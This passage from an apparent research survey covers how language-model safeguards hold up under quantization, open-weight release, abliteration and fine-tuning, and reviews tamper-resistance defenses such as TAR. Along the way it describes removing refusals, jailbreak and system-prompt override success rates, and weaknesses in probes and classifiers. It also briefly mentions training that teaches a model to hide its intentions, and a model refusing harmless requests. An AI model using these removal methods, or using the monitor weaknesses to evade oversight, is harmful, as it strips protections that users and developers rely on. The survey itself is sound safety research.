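A lower loss is better, and α sets the strength of the push. The first distance covers the 500 words or parts of words that the safe model considers most likely to come next. The second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models, because safety training affected those most. Without this restriction, a strong push made the quantized model's output incoherent.

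The researchers quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits and tested the results on SafetyBench, which measures how accurately a model answers questions about safety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 at full precision, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with the new one, which recovered about half of the loss. Qwen2-7B scored 69.4 at full precision, and the new method raised its quantized score only from 66.5 to 66.8. Llama's score varied by about a point as the researchers changed α, so a gain of 0.3 points is weak evidence of an improvement. The new method adds little time, taking 26 minutes instead of 22 to quantize Llama 2 7B. It requires the base model, which many developers of open models publish.

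Answering questions about safety correctly is also different from refusing a harmful request. Wee and colleagues measured Qwen2-7B's compliance with harmful requests as well, and their method again did better than the alternatives.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to repair safety damage caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, 10% of which they replaced with harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2% of the test requests. Q-realign chooses quantization settings that keep activations for harmless prompts almost the same and move activations for harmful prompts away from them. Linear probes trained on the original, safe model determine the direction of that move.

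At 8 bits, Q-realign reduced harmful answers to 8.7%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With weights at 4 bits, harmful answers were 13.6% and accuracy was 45.4%. When the researchers also stored the activations at 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the text became less coherent. A model can get a low harmful score because it can no longer write a sensible answer, so the score is informative only alongside a test of ability. The 8-bit repair took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

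A developer can also strengthen refusals before quantizing a model. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B another 100 steps of ordinary safety training, the success rate of harmful requests after 4-bit weight quantization fell from 21.0% to 9.0%. They then added a short stage that tests the model's safety under small random changes to its weights and trains it to withstand them. This stage left the rate at 9.0% when only the weights were quantized, but lowered it from 14.7% to 12.3% when activations were also at 4 bits. Most of the benefit came from the ordinary training.

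These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different models, prompts and definitions of harm. None of the repairs has been shown to work on a model with more than 13 billion weights. The repairs also depend on whoever quantizes the model choosing to use them. A developer that publishes only 16-bit weights leaves that choice to others, but it can give users a safer file to download by also publishing 8-bit and 4-bit versions that it has tested.

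### Classifiers, probes and steering on a quantized model

Quantizing the main model does not change a separate classifier, which gives the classifier an advantage over trained refusals. But the classifier may have more harmful answers to catch. Suppose it catches 90% of them. If the model gives harmful answers to 10.7% of harmful requests, about 1.1% of those requests result in a harmful answer that gets past both safeguards. If quantization raises the model's rate to 21.0%, that share rises to about 2.1%, even though the classifier still catches 90% of harmful answers.

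A classifier is also a model that someone may quantize to save memory. It then needs its own test at the new precision, including a check of how often it blocks harmless text. Quantization doesn't change the text of a system prompt, but the prompt's effect depends on a model whose weights have changed.

Probes and steering use the main model's activations, so quantization could affect them directly. Kadadekar measured the refusal direction, along which activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ, before and after AWQ and GPTQ quantization. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was above 0.97 in every quantized checkpoint, a rotation of less than about 14°, even in checkpoints that had lost most of their refusals. Tsatsos's probes kept working after model updates that caused larger rotations of the relevant direction, from 17° to 35°.

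So the quantized models may still have encoded that a request was harmful, even when they answered it. A probe trained on the full-precision model might flag requests that the quantized model no longer refuses, which is when a second safeguard is most useful. Duan's experiments support this more directly, since quantization alone never made a probe unusable.

Cosine similarity, however, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (6, 8) and (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second is half as long. If quantization halved the difference between harmful and harmless activations without changing its direction, the refusal direction would look perfectly stable even though the signal along it was half as strong. The signal might then be too weak to trigger a refusal, and a probe with a fixed threshold might miss attacks for the same reason. Kadadekar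 suggests measuring the strength of the signal in future work.

Rounding error was no better as a warning sign. It was 1.39 times as high in neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts as in other neurons, but that ratio was about the same whether or not a checkpoint had lost its refusals. Kadadekar's simple behavioral score, which measures how much the openings and lengths of a model's refusals have changed, did better. A cutoff on that score flagged all ten worrying combinations and cleared 23 of the other 35. The score was tuned on the same 45 combinations, so it may do worse on new ones.

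A stable direction suggests that engineers could keep using it for live steering after quantization, though they might have to adjust its strength. Quantization also changes the later layers, so they may respond differently to the same steering. Tan and colleagues provide some indirect support for reusing the direction. They used probes from the original model to guide changes to the activations of a version that had been fine-tuned and quantized, which restored refusals. But they did this by adjusting the quantization of every layer, a much larger intervention than adding a direction to the activations.

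A direct test would be to run a probe trained on the full-precision model, with its threshold unchanged, on a quantized checkpoint that has lost its refusals, such as Llama 3.2 1B in GPTQ format. The tester would count the harmful requests the probe catches and the harmless ones it flags. Steering the checkpoint along the full-precision model's refusal direction would then show whether refusals return and how much ordinary answers get worse.

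Steering written into the weights needs a separate test under quantization, because rounding acts on the edit itself. Glass and colleagues found such edits almost intact after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, while quantization replaces nearly all of them with rounded values. An edit that moves each weight by much less than one rounding step could lose much of its precision, as the unlearning did. It is probably safer to quantize first, then measure the steering direction on the quantized model and apply it at inference time.

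## Safeguards after an open-weight release: gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b, which has about 21 billion. OpenAI quantized more than 90% of these weights, rounding them to slightly over 4 bits each, and carried out the later stages of training with that rounding in place. People who download the models therefore don't have to quantize them themselves, which could weaken the models' refusals. The larger model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on computers with as little as 16 gigabytes.

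### What OpenAI trained in and what it left to others

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two kinds of trained-in safety. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the initial training data. It later trained the models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, resist jailbreaks, and follow the system prompt when a user's instructions conflict with it.

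OpenAI usually publishes a "system card" with a new model, but it called the gpt-oss document a "model card" because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe. OpenAI warns that some developers and businesses will need to add safeguards to replicate the protections around its hosted models.

One such safeguard is to filter or summarize the chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI advises developers to do this before showing the notes to users, because they may contain text that violates its policies. The company chose not to train the notes to look safe because its earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

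The gpt-oss models' refusals held up about as well as those of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time, but the models followed the system prompt less reliably than o4-mini did. Higher numbers in this table are better.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
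| Following the system prompt when a user tries to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

In the last test, gpt-oss-120b failed 22% of the time and o4-mini about 8%. A company that writes its safety rules into a system prompt would get less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini, even with identical wording. This is a problem because a system prompt is the easiest safeguard for a developer to add. OpenAI suggests that developers fine-tune the models against jailbreaks they encounter.

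### Testing the model without its safeguards

Developers of open models had often estimated potential harm by measuring how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, instead assumed that someone would remove the refusals and asked what the model could do then. If the altered model is acceptably safe, the developer can release the weights without relying on the refusals to last. Otherwise, a high refusal rate is a poor reason to release them.

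The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made versions of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and tried to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They kept these versions private.

They then made two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open models that anyone could already download.

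On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly more capable than the other open models. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

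Refusals hid much of the released model's knowledge of biological threats. On one test of long-form questions, it scored zero because it declined to answer, but after the alteration it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. OpenAI's filtering of the training data had little measurable effect, since the altered gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as a version of o4-mini that had trained on more biological data and no longer refused.

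In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Its failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time and giving up on promising approaches too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

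Wallace and colleagues did not alter the other open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might make gpt-oss more capable than they did. This second problem will get worse over time, because the test measured what skilled people could do with the weights in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better tools.

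The researchers acknowledge another weakness in comparing each new model with existing ones. If every new open model scored three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge, each developer could accurately call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the best score would have risen by 30 points. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit, like OpenAI's High threshold, that doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

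### How soon the comparison went out of date

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold and safe releases would then need new methods, such as training that resists fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, open models advanced a long way within about a year. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.AI's open model could build complete software exploits on its own. About five months before their report, their employer, Anthropic, had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with this ability.

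Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This gave defenders a valuable head start, but restricting a hosted model keeps a capability from attackers only until another developer publishes comparable weights with weaker protection.

In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open weights have at least as much to do with winning the AI race as with safety. That is a reason to want outside tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards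 and Innovation had already published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17.

### A classifier that anyone can run or leave out

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models. Whoever runs the system gives the classifier a written policy and a piece of text. The classifier reasons about whether the text violates the policy, then returns a decision and an explanation.

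A conventional classifier learns its categories from labeled examples, so changing them usually means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can edit the policy instead. A company with a coding assistant might write a policy that blocks requests for ransomware but allows questions about removing it. If the policy blocks too many legitimate questions, the company can clarify the wording the same day. The drawback is that a reasoning model with 21 or 117 billion weights needs far more computation than a probe. An operator with heavy traffic might first use a filter that needs less computation and send only suspicious text to gpt-oss-safeguard, much as Anthropic does with its cascade.

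The operator also decides whether the classifier runs and what happens to text it flags. The classifier can protect a school's chatbot from a student who asks for something dangerous, because the school, not the student, controls the software. It can't stop a person who downloads gpt-oss to write ransomware, because that person is also the operator.

### Why an open release cannot be recalled

This is why Casper and colleagues do not count external filters among the safeguards with distinct value for open models. Customer checks and account closures don't affect downloaded copies either.

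Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI was able to roll back. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. If someone found a serious fault in it, OpenAI could publish corrected weights, but anyone who wanted to exploit the fault could keep the old version.

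Casper and colleagues note that taking a model down can still make it much harder to get, even though it does nothing about existing copies. Someone who has to search for an old file on an obscure site may give up or not trust what they find.

One company may release an open model's weights, a second may fine-tune them, a third may quantize the result and a fourth may build it into a product, perhaps all in different countries. Any of them can weaken a safeguard, and it may be hard to determine afterwards who was responsible, although European law places some duties on companies that modify models.

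### Modified models on Hugging Face

Removing safeguards from open models once took time and expertise. It is now much easier, and people without the skill can download a version that someone else has altered. Many of these versions are labeled "abliterated", meaning that someone has edited the weights to remove the model's refusals. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

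Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 altered models in July, including some labeled "uncensored". This count is only a rough guide to the danger, because one altered model can appear several times in different file formats, and an uploader can alter a model without labeling it. Many of the listed models may also be small or old, so a count weighted by downloads and capability would be more informative.

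The effect of an alteration also depends on how well the original safeguards worked. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. But simple techniques already got past those restrictions most of the time, so removing the restrictions mainly saves an attacker effort. The same alteration would make a greater difference to a model that resists jailbreaks well, as gpt-oss does.

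Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. The policy applies less clearly to a model that merely no longer refuses requests, because such a model will also answer harmless questions that the original declined. In early October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered version, and that other uploaders were still promoting models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

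If the platform judges a model mainly by its description, an uploader can comply by choosing a blander name. Enforcement would work better if the platform tested what each model does, but testing thousands of uploads would be expensive, and a model that helps with attacks may be just as useful to a company testing its own defenses.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. That distinction seems right, since a platform can't stop experts from removing safeguards but can decide whether to give everyone else easy access to the modified models. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the scientific basis for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

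### Modified models as a commercial service

At the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, the same month Z.AI released the original. The startup advertises its version for offensive cybersecurity and other work that most models refuse, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). The startup told Wright that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

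Wright thinks the startup is targeting developers tired of excessive refusals. Many customers had complained that Claude Fable 5 declined harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. A safeguard that blocks too much legitimate work creates a market for models without it, which gives providers another reason to measure false alarms as well as missed attacks.

A company that hosts an altered model can control it the way OpenAI controls ChatGPT. Even if the original developer's safeguards are gone, the host can check its customers, add classifiers and cut off people who misuse the service. A regulator could also find the host. But when Wright was writing, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary safety checks exempted open models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US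 companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

### Ergo and Mistral Large 4

Large open releases continued through the end of 2026. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and agent work, on December 1. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) emphasizes speed, cost and benchmark results, comparing Ergo with other open models, including Mistral Large 4. It also says customers asked for open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware or customize it with their own data.

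A buyer deciding whether to deploy Ergo or Mistral Large 4 would want to know how the developer trained the model to handle harmful requests, which filters the developer recommends, and what the model can do once someone removes its refusals. OpenAI published evidence on the last question with gpt-oss. For the two newer models, such information is much harder to find than benchmark scores. They may still have safeguards, but a buyer should ask for evidence or test the models before assuming that they match gpt-oss.

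Customers can use Ergo through Amazon Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Amazon released it under its own license, which *Amazon Ergo* (KIberblick, 2026) describes as generous but not open source. If a developer finds out that a company has broken the terms of a license, it may have grounds to act against that company. However, a license has no technical effect on the model and is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

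Ergo's size is a more practical barrier. Its 1.1 trillion weights would take up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than eight times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Few individuals own hardware that can run it, but others can rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts an altered copy. Size may therefore reduce casual misuse while making commercial hosts more important.

### What users gain from having the weights

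Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a text-only API doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Most of what is publicly known about how probes, steering and refusals survive retraining or quantization comes from experiments on open models. Kadadekar's quantization tests, for instance, depended on weights that an independent researcher could download. OpenAI hopes researchers will use gpt-oss's unaltered chains of thought to study how to monitor a model's reasoning.

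Local control also protects users from a provider's decisions. People running a downloaded model would not have received an update like GPT-4o's sycophantic one unless they had chosen to install it. They also could not suddenly lose access, as Amazon's cloud customers did when Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn after three days. This permanence gives a hospital or a small software company a stable model to build on, though it also prevents a developer from recalling a dangerous one.

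Privacy can matter even more to a hospital, which could run the model without sending patients' records to another company. OpenAI suggests that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b came close to o3. But without web search, it gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on a difficult test of short factual questions. OpenAI says the models do not replace medical professionals. A clinic would need its own checks for errors as well as for misuse.

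Defenders benefit from capable open models too. Fasano and colleagues, who otherwise criticize GLM-5.3's release, accept that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems. A security team can use such a model on confidential code without asking a provider for an exemption or waiting for the provider to loosen a classifier.

Users can also repair an open model themselves. If a company finds a jailbreak that works on its copy of gpt-oss, it can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreak, train a probe to detect it, or both. The company can then publish the improved version on Hugging Face, where other users can adopt it, though they are not required to.

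## Training meant to resist fine-tuning: TAR and its successors

Fine-tuning can repair or erase an open model's safeguards. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to build trained-in safety that survives further training. The best-known method, TAR, looked promising at first, but TAR and most of its successors have done much worse in later tests by other researchers.

### Refusals lost by accident

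The concern goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers scored 5, the most harmful rating.

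| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each collection comes with its own system prompt. Refusals related to malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. A small set of deliberately harmful training data did far more damage, raising the rate to 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% in Llama 2.

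Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the accidental losses. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. In their example, a company fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students. If the company assumes that the model still refuses what it did before, it may not find out otherwise until a student gets a harmful answer.

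Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages are dated. Results on newer models vary widely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless data did fairly modest damage to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, but that checking training data for harmful content doesn't guarantee that refusals survive. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report a much larger effect. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with as many as 85.7% of them. That is the highest figure across several models and datasets, so it isn't typical, but a company can't tell from published averages what its own fine-tuning will do.

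Guo and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activations. In the safe version, a refusal signal grew through the later layers until it outweighed the compliance signal. Fine-tuning left the refusal signal largely in place, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. When the researchers swapped activations between the two versions, swapping those in the last layer had the greatest effect on whether the model leaned toward refusing. Accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%, so, as with quantization, a test of usefulness alone could miss the loss of safety.

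Training a small set of additional weights, as many customers do, reduced the early damage, but this protection weakened with more training data.

### How TAR works

Ordinary safety training improves the model as it will be on the day of release. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, tries to improve the model as it will be after someone has tampered with it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeat three steps many times:

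1. They run a short simulated attack, fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring back the harmful behavior.
2. They measure how much of the safeguard survived in the copy and calculate which changes to its weights would have preserved more.
3. They apply those changes to the original model, along with others that maintain its ordinary abilities.

The simulated attack is the inner part of the training. The outer part adjusts the original weights to reduce this total:

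loss = *a* × average resistance loss after the simulated attacks + *b* × ordinary-use loss before any attack

The resistance loss is high when the attacked copy behaves harmfully. The ordinary-use loss rises when the original model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its activations for that text move away from their values before TAR. The constants *a* and *b* balance resistance against usefulness.

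Suppose a model had only one weight and refused harmful requests whenever that weight was above 1.5. The weight starts at 2.0. A simulated attack on a copy of the model lowers the copy's weight by 0.8, leaving it at 1.2, so the copy complies. To reduce the resistance loss, TAR raises the original model's weight to 2.4. The same attack on a new copy now leaves the weight at 1.6, and the copy still refuses. This example assumes that the attack always lowers the weight by 0.8, although a real attack might have a different effect from a new starting point. Tamirisa and colleagues use a similar approximation because tracing the exact effect through every step of an attack would take too much computation.

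The choice of resistance loss made a large difference. An older method trained the attacked copy to predict harmful text as badly as possible. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack. For refusals, TAR trains the copy to prefer refusing over complying.

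### The original results

The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge relevant to weapons. Guessing would score 25%. They attacked each defended version of Llama 3 8B in 24 or 26 ways.

| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
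| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same attacks, models with four other safeguards averaged 61% to 66% in biology, almost as high as the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once based on a small batch of examples. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

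The biology average does not show that some attacks succeeded, and an attacker needs only one that works. Twenty of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 44% or below, but the other six raised it above 50%, and one reached 68%, close to the undefended model's score. The researchers acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning unlike its simulated attacks, and expected that later work could fix this.

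TAR was less effective at preserving refusals than at preventing attackers from recovering knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, even before any attack.

The researchers also tested circuit breakers, a safeguard that trains a model so that its activations for harmful requests point in a very different direction from before, which interrupts the harmful answer. Circuit breakers kept the conversation score at 8.0 and resisted jailbreaks in the untampered model. But after fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than with ordinary refusals. A safeguard that resists jailbreaks can therefore still be easy to remove by fine-tuning.

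### What changed when others repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated TAR's biology safeguard and RepNoise, a related method that pushes a model's activations for harmful answers toward random noise. They first released their findings in December 2024, when the TAR researchers still claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They used only the kinds of attack that each method's developers had said it could withstand.

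The simplest change was to the random seed, a number that determines chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. Qi and colleagues ran three of the TAR attacks five times each, with different seeds. TAR's published results fell within the range they found, so the original measurements were genuine. But the most successful run of each attack raised biology accuracy above 60%, though the TAR paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures. RepNoise's results also depended on the order of the examples. Its original software always used the same order, so repeating an attack produced the same result. When the researchers shuffled the examples, the most harmful run in some settings produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

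A single test is weak evidence that a defense will hold against an attacker who can try again. If an attack works one time in five, a researcher who runs it once will probably see the defense hold, but someone who runs it ten times has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Other small changes overturned the original conclusions. The attacks succeeded more consistently when the researchers used a popular training program instead of the TAR team's own, or when they slightly changed the training schedule. The first public version of TAR did no better than guessing on the standard biology test, but scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. The model had therefore kept much of the knowledge, and people could get at it without modifying the model.

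A second version of TAR fixed the format problem but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions. Its abilities also declined on a wider range of tasks than the original researchers had measured.

Fine-tuning on data without the hazardous material still restored much of the biology knowledge. That data couldn't have taught the model the knowledge again, so TAR had apparently made it hard to reach without removing it. Zhang and colleagues' quantization tests revealed a similar weakness in other unlearning methods. This weakness is one reason some developers try to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data from the start.

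Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly what such defenses can withstand, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defenses are useless.

### TamperBench

Researchers had tested most defenses with their own attacks and measures of harm, which made the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, including TAR and circuit breakers. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering, eight that changed the weights and one that changed the activations.

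For nearly every combination of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 configurations and reported the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. A model that originally scored 45%, for instance, could fall to 40.5%. Without this limit, the results would have exaggerated the danger, because a model that has lost much of its ability may comply with every request and still be of little help to a criminal. When the researchers ignored lost ability, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

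Even with the limit, at least one kind of tampering raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 in every model. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Some smaller models scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12% of harmful requests, only slightly more than the 10% refused by the one with 8 billion weights.

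Two of the nine kinds of tampering represented accidents, in which someone fine-tunes a model on harmless text, and the other seven were malicious. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the score averaged 0.35 after accidental tampering and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The accidental figure is probably higher than a real accident would produce, because the researchers searched for the most harmful of 40 configurations. A company adapting a model for its own work would have no reason to run that search.

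The added defenses helped a little with accidents and hardly at all with attacks. CRL, a defense that extends circuit breakers, lowered the accidental score from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the malicious average at 0.85. Hossain and colleagues had named CRL, then called Triplet, as a leading defense in the first version of TamperBench, released in February 2026. The later version concludes that current defenses largely fail.

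TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and its model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But TAR's model scored only 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap was due to TAR's model often failing to answer in the requested format. A more lenient grader raised its score to 24%, which is still a severe loss.

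Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. Four left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. Two others reduced the general knowledge of the Llama models to 9% or less, yet most of the harmfulness returned after an attack. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

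Larger models didn't appear to be more resistant either. In smaller trials, harmful fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B's to 0.93, both higher than the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families under the same kind of attack. But TamperBench measured whether refusals survive, so its results don't apply directly to models that never learned the dangerous material.

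### Anchoring and self-destruction

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defenses, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and offers an explanation for these failures. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, and each defense is designed mainly to prevent one or the other. Anchoring is meant to keep the model from becoming harmful. Self-destruction lets fine-tuning make the model harmful but is meant to ruin its general abilities in the process.

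The researchers reduced the fifteen methods to four templates for the loss that a developer minimizes before release. In the table, θ stands for the model's weights. *L*align is high if the model fails to refuse harmful requests or answers ordinary ones badly, *L*harm is high if it is bad at predicting harmful answers, and *L*cap is high if it is bad at ordinary tasks. The coefficients λ, β and α set how much each term counts.

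| Template | What training minimizes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | the worst *L*align(θ + δ) for any limited change δ, plus λ *L*cap(θ) | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | *L*align(θ) − β *L*harm(θ) + α *P*(θ) | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | *L*align(θ) + λ *R*(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | *L*align(θ) + a loss that links harmful and ordinary behavior | SEAM, SDD |

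**Robust region.** Training finds the most damaging change to the weights or activations, within some limit, and teaches the model to refuse despite it. In the example with one weight, a model at 2.4 keeps refusing after any change smaller than 0.9, but the training doesn't protect it from larger changes.

**Information removal.** Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The extra term *P* is high when activations for harmful text still contain useful structure, so reducing *P* scrambles those activations. The scrambling affects the activations the model has at release, and later training can rebuild the useful structure.

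**Look-ahead** is TAR's approach, and it can serve either strategy depending on the penalty *R*. In TAR, the penalty is high if the attacked copy behaves harmfully. Booster penalizes the progress an attacker makes in a single simulated step. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

**Coupling trap.** SEAM arranges the weights so that learning harmful answers damages the model's ordinary abilities. A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of (2, 0) for its harmful loss and (−1, 1) for its capability loss. A small attack step that changes the weights by (−0.2, 0) reduces the harmful loss by about 0.4, as the attacker wants, but raises the capability loss by about 0.2. SDD pursues the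 same goal by training the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers, so that unlearning this habit should damage its ability to follow instructions.

All four templates protect the model only near its released weights, or against attacks like the ones the developer anticipated. In the SEAM example, the gradients change as the weights do, so they may stop opposing each other partway through a long attack.

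### What happened when the attacker kept training

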